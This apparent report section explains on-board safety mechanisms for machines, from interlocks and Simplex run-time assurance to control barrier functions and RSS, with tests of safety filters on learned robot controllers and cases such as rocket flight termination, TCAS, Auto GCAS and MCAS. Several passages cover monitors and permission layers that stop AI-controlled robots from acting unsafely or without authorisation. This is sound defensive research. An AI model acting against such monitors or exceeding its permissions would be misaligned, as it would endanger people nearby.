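On-board safety mechanisms can handle failures that are too fast for a distant person. The oldest contain no software, while the newest can keep a robot within safe limits even when a neural network controls it and nobody can fully predict its behavior. These mechanisms work best against dangers that the machine can measure and still has time to avoid. That includes many collisions, but not an evacuation order or a fault that a thousand cars share.

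### Interlocks, stops and boundaries

An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a lift whose doors cannot open while it is moving and which cannot move while they are open. Many factory robots stand behind a fence with an interlocked gate, and opening the gate stops the arm. The interlock does not have to judge whether anyone is in danger, which makes it easy to test but also means that it stops the arm when nobody is at risk.

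An emergency stop lets a person halt the machine, usually with a red button that either cuts the power at once or brakes the machine before cutting it. This override needs no network, but somebody has to be within reach of the button. Mobile machines often have an automatic version too, in which an onboard computer stops the machine if a regular "heartbeat" signal from any critical part goes missing. Designers can treat the radio link to a control centre the same way, so that losing the link stops the machine. If the leading explanation of the Wuhan stoppage is right, something like this happened to about 100 robotaxis at once.

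Fences are impractical where people work next to robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, therefore includes methods for shared workspaces. In one, called speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before that distance becomes too short. Another limits how hard the robot can push if it touches someone.

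A robot arm that slows down as people approach can keep working much closer to them. If a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while its arm moves towards them at 1 m/s, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time and the arm about 0.3 metres. The robot therefore has to start reacting when they are 1.1 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement error. Slowing the arm to 0.25 m/s, so that it reacts in the same time but then stops in 0.1 seconds, reduces the 1.1 metres to 0.36 metres.

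An onboard geofence does a similar job for places. The machine compares its position with a boundary on a stored map, and turns back or stops before crossing it. This works without a connection, but the machine needs an accurate position and an up-to-date map. A drone can use the same map to avoid an airport for years, but a car needs a new boundary every time a road crew closes off part of a road.

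Moving to a minimal risk condition is harder, because the machine has to choose a safe state and find a way to reach it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that road vehicles and hovering drones can come to rest, but a fixed-wing aircraft may have to circle and a spacecraft may have to enter a safe orbit.

### Run-time assurance, step by step

Ideally, engineers would prove that a machine's main control software never does anything dangerous, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification as not yet possible for realistic systems with learned parts. It recommends enforcing limits while the system runs. The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois pioneered. It was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on dangerous equipment and update control software safely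 while the equipment was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

The design combines a complex controller, which performs well but has no safety guarantee, with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor switches between them. It repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as to keep accelerating.
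2. The monitor predicts the machine's position and speed a moment after carrying out that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If so, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup takes over while recovery is still possible.
5. The complex controller regains control once the machine is back within safe limits or, in some designs, only after a further condition, such as a person's approval.

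The check in step 3 is stricter than checking whether the machine is safe now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. It has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. For a car heading straight for a wall, the highest speed from which it can still stop is

v = √(2 × braking rate × distance)

If the brakes slow the car by 4 m/s every second and the wall is 50 metres away, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) or less. At 25 m/s, it would need 78 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to act before the car exceeds 20 m/s, even though the wall still looks far away.

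Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance. This method needs little computation on board but becomes impractical for complicated machines. Alternatively, the onboard computer can keep simulating the backup manoeuvre as the machine moves. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

The guarantee depends on the monitor and the backup, so engineers can change the complex controller without repeating the proof. This helps fleets that receive frequent updates. For example, one update led Waymo's cars to drive past school buses. A separate monitor with a fixed rule against passing an extended stop arm might have stopped them from doing so, if it could recognise the stop arm without relying on the changed software.

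Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller and cannot replace it. The approach is also starting to appear in technical guidance. Sharma and Pursiainen cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report that discusses putting non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

### Control barrier functions

Switching between two controllers can be abrupt. Near the safety limit, a car might alternate rapidly between accelerating and braking at full force. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections, because it limits how quickly the machine may approach danger. Engineers first define a number h that describes how safe the machine's state x is, where x might include its position and speed. The safe set contains all states with

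h(x) ≥ 0

The machine may then use only controls that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes. The function α equals zero when h is zero and increases with h. The safety margin h may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, only more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents the main theorem, that a machine that starts in the safe set and always satisfies this condition never leaves the set. If a disturbance pushes the machine out, h becomes negative and the condition requires h to rise again.

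For a small robot whose software can set its speed directly, h can be the distance to a wall in metres, with α(h) = 0.5h. The robot may then approach the wall at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 metres away, 1 m/s at 2 metres and zero at the wall. A car cannot change its speed instantly, so its h has to include speed as well. One choice is h = 2 × braking rate × distance − speed², which is positive only while the car could stop with room to spare. It is zero for the car 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s.

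A safety filter applies this condition to each command from the main controller and outputs the closest permitted command. If the small robot's controller commands 7 m/s at 10 metres from the wall, the filter reduces the speed to 5 m/s, but it leaves a command of 3 m/s unchanged. The main controller still determines where the robot goes and how it does its task.

The theorem only helps if a permitted command always exists, so a filter, like the Simplex monitor, has to keep a safe option available. A badly chosen h may let a car go so fast that the condition later requires more braking than its brakes can deliver. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) compared several filters on vehicles with learned controllers. Vehicles using a standard filter that looked only one step ahead still collided, even though the filter used their exact shapes.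 None collided when the filter also checked a backup manoeuvre further into the future, even with approximate shapes.

### How much distance a slow response costs

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies the same idea to traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They turned five common-sense rules into mathematics, beginning with not hitting anyone from behind. To follow that rule, a car has to keep enough distance to survive a defined worst case. The car in front brakes hard without warning. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes only gently. The required gap is

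d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v_f² / 2b₂

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's highest acceleration. The rear car brakes gently at rate b₁, and the front car brakes hard at rate b₂. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

The table shows the calculation for two cars at 20 m/s, with a = 2, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 8 m/s². A car that responds by itself might take 0.5 seconds. The longer response time is for a car that must wait for a remote person to react.

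| Part of the calculation | 0.5 s response | 2.5 s response |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the original speed during the response | 10.0 m | 50.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating during the response | 0.3 m | 6.3 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 55.1 m | 78.1 m |
| Minus the front car's braking distance | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Required gap | 40.4 m | 109.4 m |

Two more seconds of response time add 69 metres to the gap. Some of this comes from the pessimistic assumption that the rear car accelerates until it responds. If it held its speed, the gaps would be 35 and 75 metres, still a difference of 40 metres. And 2.5 seconds is optimistic for a remote person, who may need many times longer to understand an unfamiliar scene. In busy traffic, other cars would constantly move into a gap of 109 metres.

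RSS requires no central coordination. A car can calculate its limit for each nearby vehicle separately and follow the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there will be no collisions if all road users follow the rules and the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since formally verified distance rules from RSS. But RSS guarantees only that a car will not cause a crash. A car surrounded by traffic cannot stop another driver from hitting it.

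A car can also use RSS to determine when remote computing is safe. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) studies cars that send some of their work, such as path planning, to a server. This can save energy and computing power on board, but the wireless connection slows the car's response. The paper's system calculates the safe gap for both the remote and the on-board response. When the gap is too short for the remote response, the car prepares its own planner while the server continues planning. The car then takes over, braking if necessary, before the gap becomes too short to switch back to on-board planning.

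Suppose the remote response takes 2.5 seconds, the on-board response 0.5 seconds and the switch 0.1 seconds. With the same speeds and braking rates as before, the car would prepare its own planner when the gap fell below 109.4 metres and take over at about 43.5 metres. Dehler and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real car. It lets a remote system contribute only while there is enough time.

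### Tests on machines with learned controllers

The most detailed recent numbers come from a robot arm. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, added a safety filter to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The filter maps occupied space from sensor data and applies a control barrier function to the whole arm and anything it is holding. The researchers did not retrain the model. They compared it with and without the filter in 1,600 simulated attempts at tasks in cluttered spaces, and also tested an earlier filter called VLSA.

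| Controller | Attempts without a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| With VLSA | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| With VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The new filter prevented the most collisions, but the robot completed fewer tasks with it than with the older filter. In one group of tasks, which varied the object the robot had to pick up, completion fell from 49.5% without a filter to 39.0% with VLPSA. The arm sometimes kept reaching for an object that the filter prevented it from touching. Even so, the share of those tasks completed without a collision nearly doubled, from 20.8% to 38.2%.

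Wilkinson and colleagues then tried the filter on a real arm that had learned to put a banana in a bowl from 430 demonstrations, none of which included obstacles. Without the filter, the arm finished the task but hit several objects. With the filter, it avoided them all, and it also completed the task twice in a row while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The network produced new plans 10 times a second, and the filter checked the movements 150 times a second.

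Other researchers have had similar results with vehicles. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tested a filter on a simulated junction, with 100 test cases for each number of vehicles. Without the filter, there were 4 collisions in the three-vehicle cases, 12 in the four-vehicle cases and 15 in the five-vehicle cases. The filter prevented all of them, but it also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely without it.

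In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex system on a physical mobile robot. The system can choose between several verified backup controllers, which gives the main controller more room to operate. It kept the robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and also protected a controller that had learned by imitation.

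The evidence is more mixed for legged robots. In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) built a filter for a four-legged robot that simulates its next five footsteps and looks for safer places to step if it predicts a collision. The filter greatly reduced contact with obstacles, but in simulation the robot still touched them for about 30 time steps per run. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a learned filter, trained first in simulation and then with recordings from a physical humanoid. A learned filter can cover dangers that are hard to write down as formulas. But as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, its protection is only as good as what it has learned, so it loses part of the appeal of a simple, verified monitor.

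Safety mechanisms can also enforce permissions. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put a separate layer of software between an AI agent and the robot it controls. The layer checks whether each action is allowed, monitors the robot for problems as it acts, and can stop the action, undo steps or hand over to a person. In 1,000 simulated trials, it blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, it reduced how often robots continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2% of cases. A 22.2% rate would still be unacceptable for a machine that could kill someone.

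These results suggest that on-board protection can make learned controllers much safer. Most of the tests were simulations and the physical ones were brief, so they do not establish how often a commercial fleet would crash.

### Guarantees depend on sensors and models

Even with VLPSA, the simulated arm collided in 8.8% of attempts, although the mathematics appears to rule out collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the collisions to a quirk of the simulator, obstacles that never came into the sensors' view, and objects that slipped in the robot's grip, which left the filter with the wrong shape for them. On real hardware, an obstacle can also move too fast for the map to track or the arm to avoid.

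The proof for a control barrier function likewise applies to a model of the machine. If the model overestimates how well the brakes work or the position estimate is wrong, the machine can be outside the safe set while its computer still calculates a positive h. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) is one attempt to address this problem, but larger margins for error leave the machine less room to operate.

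RSS has the same weakness. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that a car cannot be sure of keeping its distance from a vehicle it has not detected, and that rain and snow lengthen braking distances. In the earlier example with a 0.5-second response, suppose that worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s². The required gap rises from 40.4 to 58.8 metres, and a car that still assumes 4 m/s² will follow too closely. *VLM-CASE* (2026) notes that fixed values are either unsafe in bad conditions or too cautious in good ones.

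In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that checks for obstacles a car's learned perception has missed. It uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a simple method that is certain to detect an obstacle if it is tall enough for its distance. From this they calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. They are unusually explicit that this guarantee assumes the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. The guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs into the road. The monitor might well detect the child and brake, but nobody has proved that it will do so in time.

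A monitor also has to fail for different reasons from the software it checks. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same obstacle about once in a million. If both rely on the same faulty component, the monitor may add almost no protection. Bansal and colleagues turn this requirement into a precise design rule. The monitor may use information from a function independent of the obstacle detector, such as lane detection, but not from anything the detector itself depends on.

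### When stopping is the hazard

Many local mechanisms assume that stopping is safe. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm, but cutting the power to a hovering drone makes it fall. On a road, the danger depends on where the car stops and who is behind it. RSS requires the car behind to leave enough room for hard braking, but many human drivers do not.

A fallback manoeuvre can also be wrong because the machine has assessed its situation incorrectly. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Cruise accident to illustrate how an early error in perception spreads through a system. The Cruise car should have stayed still, whereas the cars on Wuhan's fast roads should have moved to the side, so a car has to identify its situation correctly to choose the right fallback.

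Designers must also decide how readily a mechanism should intervene. Hobbs and colleagues compare lifts with aircraft. A lift door should reopen at the slightest sign of an obstruction, because a false alarm does little harm and passengers can take the stairs. False alarms in an aircraft's collision-avoidance system are much more serious, because pilots who experience them may switch the system off. The harm from a false alarm in a driverless car depends on where it happens, since an unnecessary stop is harmless in a car park but dangerous on a freeway.

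One remedy is to let the main controller make another plan before the safety mechanism overrides it. The system that Bansal and colleagues started from could respond to a missed obstacle only by braking to a full stop. In their new design, the monitor sends the obstacle's location to the driving software and requests another plan. The monitor brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe. For an obstacle in the next lane, it only releases the accelerator.

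A safe stop can still leave a machine stuck. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes adding a safety layer to a network trained to fly a drone through mazes. The layer prevented all observed contact with the walls, but fewer drones reached the goal. It corrected about two-fifths of the network's commands, including some that would not have led to a collision. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains part of the problem. A filter can push a learned controller into situations that were rare in its training, where it performs badly. Braking along the original path avoids this but does not help the robot find a way around the obstacle. The paper's solution is to train the robot on several ways of completing each task.

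Better training should reduce the number of stuck machines, and remote staff can help those that remain.

### What remains for a centre

A car can satisfy every safety condition and still be somewhere it should not be. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing safety filters for driving mainly check for collisions, road edges and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. It proposes also checking whether a command would take the vehicle into a restricted area or leave it unable to complete its journey. This check can run on board, but somebody has to tell the vehicle which areas are restricted.

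If a software update introduces the same mistake into the monitor of every car in a fleet, each monitor will report that all is well. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) includes such silent failures after updates among the things a test of robot safety should cover, along with how long a human override takes and how complete the records are. Records from on-board mechanisms could provide an early warning, for example by showing that many cars started braking for phantom obstacles on the day after an update.

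The following tasks are difficult or impossible for a machine to do alone.

| Task for a centre | Why a single machine cannot do it | How soon it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Send closures, evacuation orders and outage warnings | The facts lie beyond its sensors | Before the machine reaches the area |
| Compare interventions and near misses | It cannot distinguish an unusual event from a shared defect | Within hours or days, depending on the danger |
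| Restrict or withdraw a defective fleet | Its own monitor may have the same defect | Within minutes if lives are at risk, otherwise at the next depot visit |
| Decide which machine moves first in a jam | Each may have a good reason to wait | Within minutes |
| Recover a machine that has stopped safely | It may have no safe move left | Within minutes, or sooner if it blocks an ambulance |

None of these tasks involves braking or steering at the last moment. A public authority can also influence those actions without a live connection by setting the rules in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose the braking and response values in RSS because these determine how much risk a car may impose on others. If regulators set a higher value for the front car's maximum braking, every car would keep a longer distance, which would somewhat reduce the flow of traffic.

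Enforcing road closures requires both a control centre and an on-board geofence. If the car loses its connection, it keeps obeying the last boundary it received, but it will miss any later closure and may avoid a road that has since reopened.

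## Where has on-board protection replaced or overruled central control?

Rocket launches are the clearest case of a centre giving up a live override. From the start of the Space Age, an officer on the ground followed each American rocket and could order its destruction. On most US launches, only a computer on the rocket can now make that decision. Aviation's record is more mixed. Before one mid-air collision, a controller contradicted an on-board warning, and in two other crashes an on-board mechanism forced the aircraft down.

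### From an officer's key to a box on the rocket

A rocket that strays off course could fall on a town while its tanks still hold a lot of fuel, so rockets carry explosive charges that can break them up before they reach people.

Under the older system, a Mission Flight Control Officer decided when to fire the charges. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* describes a room at Cape Canaveral, Florida, where staff at a console turned a key to destroy an errant rocket. According to NASA's *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)*, this required radars, telemetry antennas, decoders, certified displays and powerful command transmitters on the ground, plus a command receiver and a radar transponder on the rocket. Salt air corroded the ground equipment at Cape Canaveral, and animals chewed through the wires.

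As Gifford explains in *New automated system ensures launch safety*, the range (the organisation that runs the launch area) had to allow for delays in signalling, processing and display, and for the officer's own response time. It also needed a clear line of sight to the rocket. The officer therefore had to act while the rocket was still well short of anyone it could hurt.

NASA estimates that removing the officer saves 3 to 5 seconds. A rocket drifting towards a populated area at 1,000 m/s covers 3 to 5 kilometres in that time. The on-board system can let the rocket fly that much further before destroying it, which gives its guidance more time to bring it back on course.

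The new device, usually called an autonomous flight safety system, works in five steps, which NASA and Herman, in *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*, describe in similar terms:

1. Safety analysts at the range write the rules for the mission, such as the corridor that the rocket has to stay in.
2. Staff load these rules into the rocket's safety unit as data files.
3. In flight, satellite navigation and inertial sensors, which measure the rocket's own motion, tell the unit where the rocket is and how fast it is moving.
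4. Redundant processors compare this information with the rules.
5. If the rocket breaks a rule, the unit ends the flight by firing the charges or cutting the thrust.

This is close to the simplest form of run-time assurance, with destruction as the backup. NASA's unit weighs less than three pounds and can take data from up to five combinations of sensors.

### Evidence that the box can be trusted

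NASA requires the unit to be 99.9% reliable, with 95% statistical confidence. Proving that by testing alone would take about 3,000 consecutive successful trials. No rocket programme could encounter that many real emergencies, so engineers also have to rely on analysis, component tests and redundancy.

They also flew the system in "shadow mode", in which it made decisions during real launches but could not carry them out. Rocket Lab's Electron had made four such flights by the time of NASA's presentation. Shadow flights are a good test of whether the unit would destroy a healthy rocket by mistake, but a much weaker test of whether it would destroy a failing one in time, because most of the flights go well.

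Destroying a rocket by mistake matters most when astronauts are aboard. Bob Cabana, a former shuttle commander who then directed NASA's Kennedy Space Center, argued that a computer may make the decision more safely than a person, according to Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*. A person who sees a rocket nearing the edge of its flight corridor may destroy it just as its guidance is bringing it back. A fast enough computer can detect the correction and wait. He added the condition "if done correctly" and said that NASA still had work to do before approving the system for crews.

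The on-board system first flew operationally on 19 February 2017, on a SpaceX Falcon 9 whose booster landed back at Cape Canaveral minutes after launch. Returning boosters strengthen the case for automation, because an officer might struggle to follow several falling objects at once. Each object can carry its own on-board system.

Brigadier General Stephen Purdy, who commanded the Cape Canaveral range, estimated that a launch with a ground-based destroy command used about 16 range systems, compared with about five with the on-board system. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports an estimate that the on-board system would free 13 staff once every launch company adopted it. The range no longer has to spend days reconfiguring its instruments between different types of rocket.

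These figures come from organisations that wanted the change, and they measure equipment and labour, not accidents. Colonel Andy Wulfestieg, then safety chief at the Vandenberg range in California, claimed only that the new system was as safe as the old one.

### The authority moved to before the launch

When a launch uses the on-board system, the ground transmitters "cannot terminate a missile or a rocket in flight", Wulfestieg told Gifford. If that system wrongly lets a rocket continue, nobody at the range can stop it.

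The range still decides what counts as dangerous. Its chief engineer at Cape Canaveral, Howard Schindzielorz, described its public-safety role as "unchanged", because its staff still write the mission rules and set requirements for the system's design, testing and reliability. Herman quotes him as saying that the work shifts to "the front-end of the launch process". People also confirm that the unit holds the correct rules, that the weather is acceptable and that the range is clear of ships and aircraft. After an accident, they warn air traffic and investigate. NASA expects the live data link to remain for awareness and later analysis, but safety would not depend on it.

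The centre can therefore stop a launch, but not a rocket already in flight. This is strong evidence against the idea that a dangerous machine always needs a live override from outside. It isn't a complete counterexample to the presupposition version of the claim, because people still watch the rocket and its powered flight lasts only minutes. The arrangement also depends on central planning that a taxi company cannot do. The range clears the sea and sky beforehand so that destroying the rocket is tolerable, whereas a robotaxi has to reach a safe state on a street full of people.

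Setting the rules in advance also means that the on-board unit will apply a badly drawn corridor exactly as written, even when an officer might have noticed that it made no sense in the circumstances. This makes the checks before launch more important than they used to be.

### The slow destruction of Starship

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, on its first full test flight. Five of the booster's 33 engines failed, the two stages did not separate, and the rocket spun out of control over the Gulf of Mexico. The on-board system issued a destroy command. According to the company's account in Aerospace America, all the detonators fired as expected, but the rocket did not break up immediately.

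The tanks took roughly 40 seconds to rupture. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, called this "way too long" and expected the US aviation regulator, the FAA, to require the system to be requalified, according to MyRGV (2023). The delay was eight times the most time NASA expects to save by removing the officer. In a letter closing the accident investigation, the FAA (2023) noted 63 corrective actions for the company. They covered leaks, fires and the launch pad, and included more analysis and testing of the flight safety system.

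The computer gave the command, but the charges did not break the rocket apart quickly enough. This was not a failure of autonomous judgement, because an officer firing the same charges manually would have faced the same wait. Moving the decision on board removed one source of delay but did not affect the strength of the tanks.

### How far the change has gone

In 2019 the US military told companies using its two main ranges to adopt the on-board system by 1 October 2025. SpaceX adopted it early, and the FAA approved it for SpaceX, Rocket Lab and Virgin Orbit rockets, according to Defense Daily. United Launch Alliance's older Atlas and Delta rockets never had it. *Enabling Massive Gains in U.S. Launch Frequency* (Schill, 2026) reports that the company obtained waivers for a small number of launches after the deadline.

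Some military test vehicles could not switch either, so the Space Force will provide ground-based destruction until October 2030. Maintaining the old transmitters for even a few users who still need them reduces the savings.

Launches from the two ranges rose from about 10 a year in the mid-2010s to more than 100 a year in the mid-2020s. Schill regards the on-board system as crucial to this growth, although satellite constellations supplied most of the demand, and reusable rockets and new licensing rules also helped. The centre handled the growth partly by giving up a live control that had become a bottleneck, whereas the growth version of the claim implies that ten times as many launches would need more live control from the centre.

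### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Rockets avoid conflicting orders because only the on-board unit can give the order. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany had on-board advisory systems whose advice conflicted with that of a controller on the ground.

The aircraft were a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane. Both carried TCAS, a collision-warning system that needs no ground station. Each TCAS unit sends a signal to the other plane's transponder, a radio device that replies with the aircraft's altitude. The two units then coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend.

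One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual collision alert on his display. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger on their radar but could not reach him by phone.

About 43 seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a climb instruction to the same crew and a descend instruction to the cargo crew. The Russian crew continued down, and the controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated his own. The cargo crew followed TCAS and also descended, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

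In 2004, Germany's accident investigator, the BFU, reported two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Russian crew followed his instructions instead of the TCAS advice. The BFU also found two underlying causes: the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Swiss air-traffic company had for years tolerated leaving one controller alone at night.

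Seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after a similar conflict between instructions from a controller and TCAS. About 100 people were hurt when one jet manoeuvred to avoid the other. The ambiguity in the rules was therefore already a known danger.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following TCAS would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is responding to TCAS, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Engineers later improved the TCAS software so that it reverses its advice more reliably when one aircraft moves the wrong way.

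The controller can normally see all the traffic and everyone's route. But in the last half-minute before a collision, TCAS, the on-board collision-avoidance system, has more current information and can coordinate both aircraft. The two aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. If both crews had followed the same instructions, from either source, the aircraft might have stayed apart. The rule therefore gives TCAS priority for a few seconds, then returns authority to the controller.

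### A mechanism that overrules the pilot

In fighter aircraft, the on-board Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) overrules the pilot, not a distant centre. It addresses one type of accident, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. Such accidents account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a description of the system by its co-developer, Lockheed Martin.

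The system compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it calculates that a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It acts at the last possible moment because pilots often fly low on purpose and would distrust a system that kept interrupting them. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighters, holds as a principle that the system should activate only when it has to.

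In a simplified calculation, an F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s loses about 140 metres of height during a pull-up of this strength, plus 100 metres for each second before the pull-up begins. A remote supervisor who needed even five seconds to react would have to start responding 500 metres higher, where many dives are still deliberate.

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm, said the automatic ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and announced that Israel's F-16s would get it. Lockheed Martin had already given the same total on a page that refers to 2019 and 2020 as future years, so the true number may now be higher. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 12 pilots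 and 11 aircraft.

The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths in this category. If the category accounts for 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths, the system would prevent nearly three-quarters of the total. Both figures come from organisations that developed the system, and neither accounts for harm from wrong activations. Still, the individual rescues are persuasive. In one recorded case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre, and the aircraft began to recover by itself before the student woke and helped.

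Auto GCAS acts without the pilot's permission, though the pilot can override it. That makes it more useful than a warning, which can't help an unconscious pilot. The US Navy's Super Hornet and Growler jets have had only a warning system, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Aviation Week reports that the Navy is about to start installing the automatic version.

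### MCAS and the single faulty sensor

Boeing's MCAS, the flight-control software that Shneiderman uses as an example of excessive automation, also pushed an aircraft away from a danger without the pilot's approval. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the model's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

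During development, Boeing increased the largest tail movement MCAS could make from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again five seconds after a pilot countered it. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

In October 2018 the sensor in use on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

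Pilots could override MCAS with a pair of switches that cut electric power to the tail mechanism. But the Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the manual. The Ethiopian crew had been told about it and used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently could not move the tail by hand, and they restored the power.

The central response was slower than the failure but still important. Satellite tracking showed that the two flights had followed similar paths, and regulators around the world grounded the model. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

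These changes kept the protection on board but reduced its authority and gave it better information. Central authorities found the shared defect and kept the aircraft out of service until the manufacturer fixed it, but nobody proposed having ground staff approve each movement of the tail.

### DJI removes its digital fences

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the consumer drones in the United States, has instead loosened its on-board restrictions. For years its drones would not take off or fly in certain places, such as around major airports, unless the user got an unlock from the company. In January 2025 it replaced these hard geofences in the US with warnings that the operator can dismiss.

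This moved authority from the drone and DJI's central map to the operator. DJI argued that US rules make the operator responsible and that regulators by then had other ways to identify a drone. The old geofences had also obstructed legitimate work. A drone cannot detect whether its operator has permission to inspect an airport roof, so police officers, firefighters and inspectors sometimes had to wait for DJI to unlock it.

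Brendan Schulman, DJI's former policy head, warned that the change could have an enormous effect, especially among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Supporters of the change can reply that a geofence works only where its map is correct. Days before DJI's announcement, one of its drones struck an aircraft fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Flight restrictions were in force there, and the drone pilot's lawyer said his client had relied on the drone's geofence.

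Nobody seems to have published a reliable measurement of what happened after DJI lifted its no-fly zones in January 2025. The FAA collects reports of drones near airports, but these are mostly sightings by pilots who cannot identify the maker. The months before the change are also a poor baseline, because public alarm about drones over New Jersey in late 2024 produced thousands of reports, many of them mistaken. A fair comparison would need flight records from DJI drones inside the former no-fly zones, from before and after the change.

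### When local protection can have the last word

| Mechanism | Danger and response | Information | Who prevails in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket safety unit | Rocket breaks a mission rule; end the flight | Several satellite and inertial sensors | The unit |
| TCAS at Überlingen | Two aircraft converge; one climbs, one descends | Signals exchanged by both aircraft | Unclear in 2002, TCAS since 2003 |
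| Auto GCAS | Crash into the ground is imminent; roll level and pull up | Navigation data and terrain map | The pilot, if able to act |
| Original MCAS | Nose seems too high; push it down, repeatedly | One sensor | The pilots in principle, with difficulty in practice |
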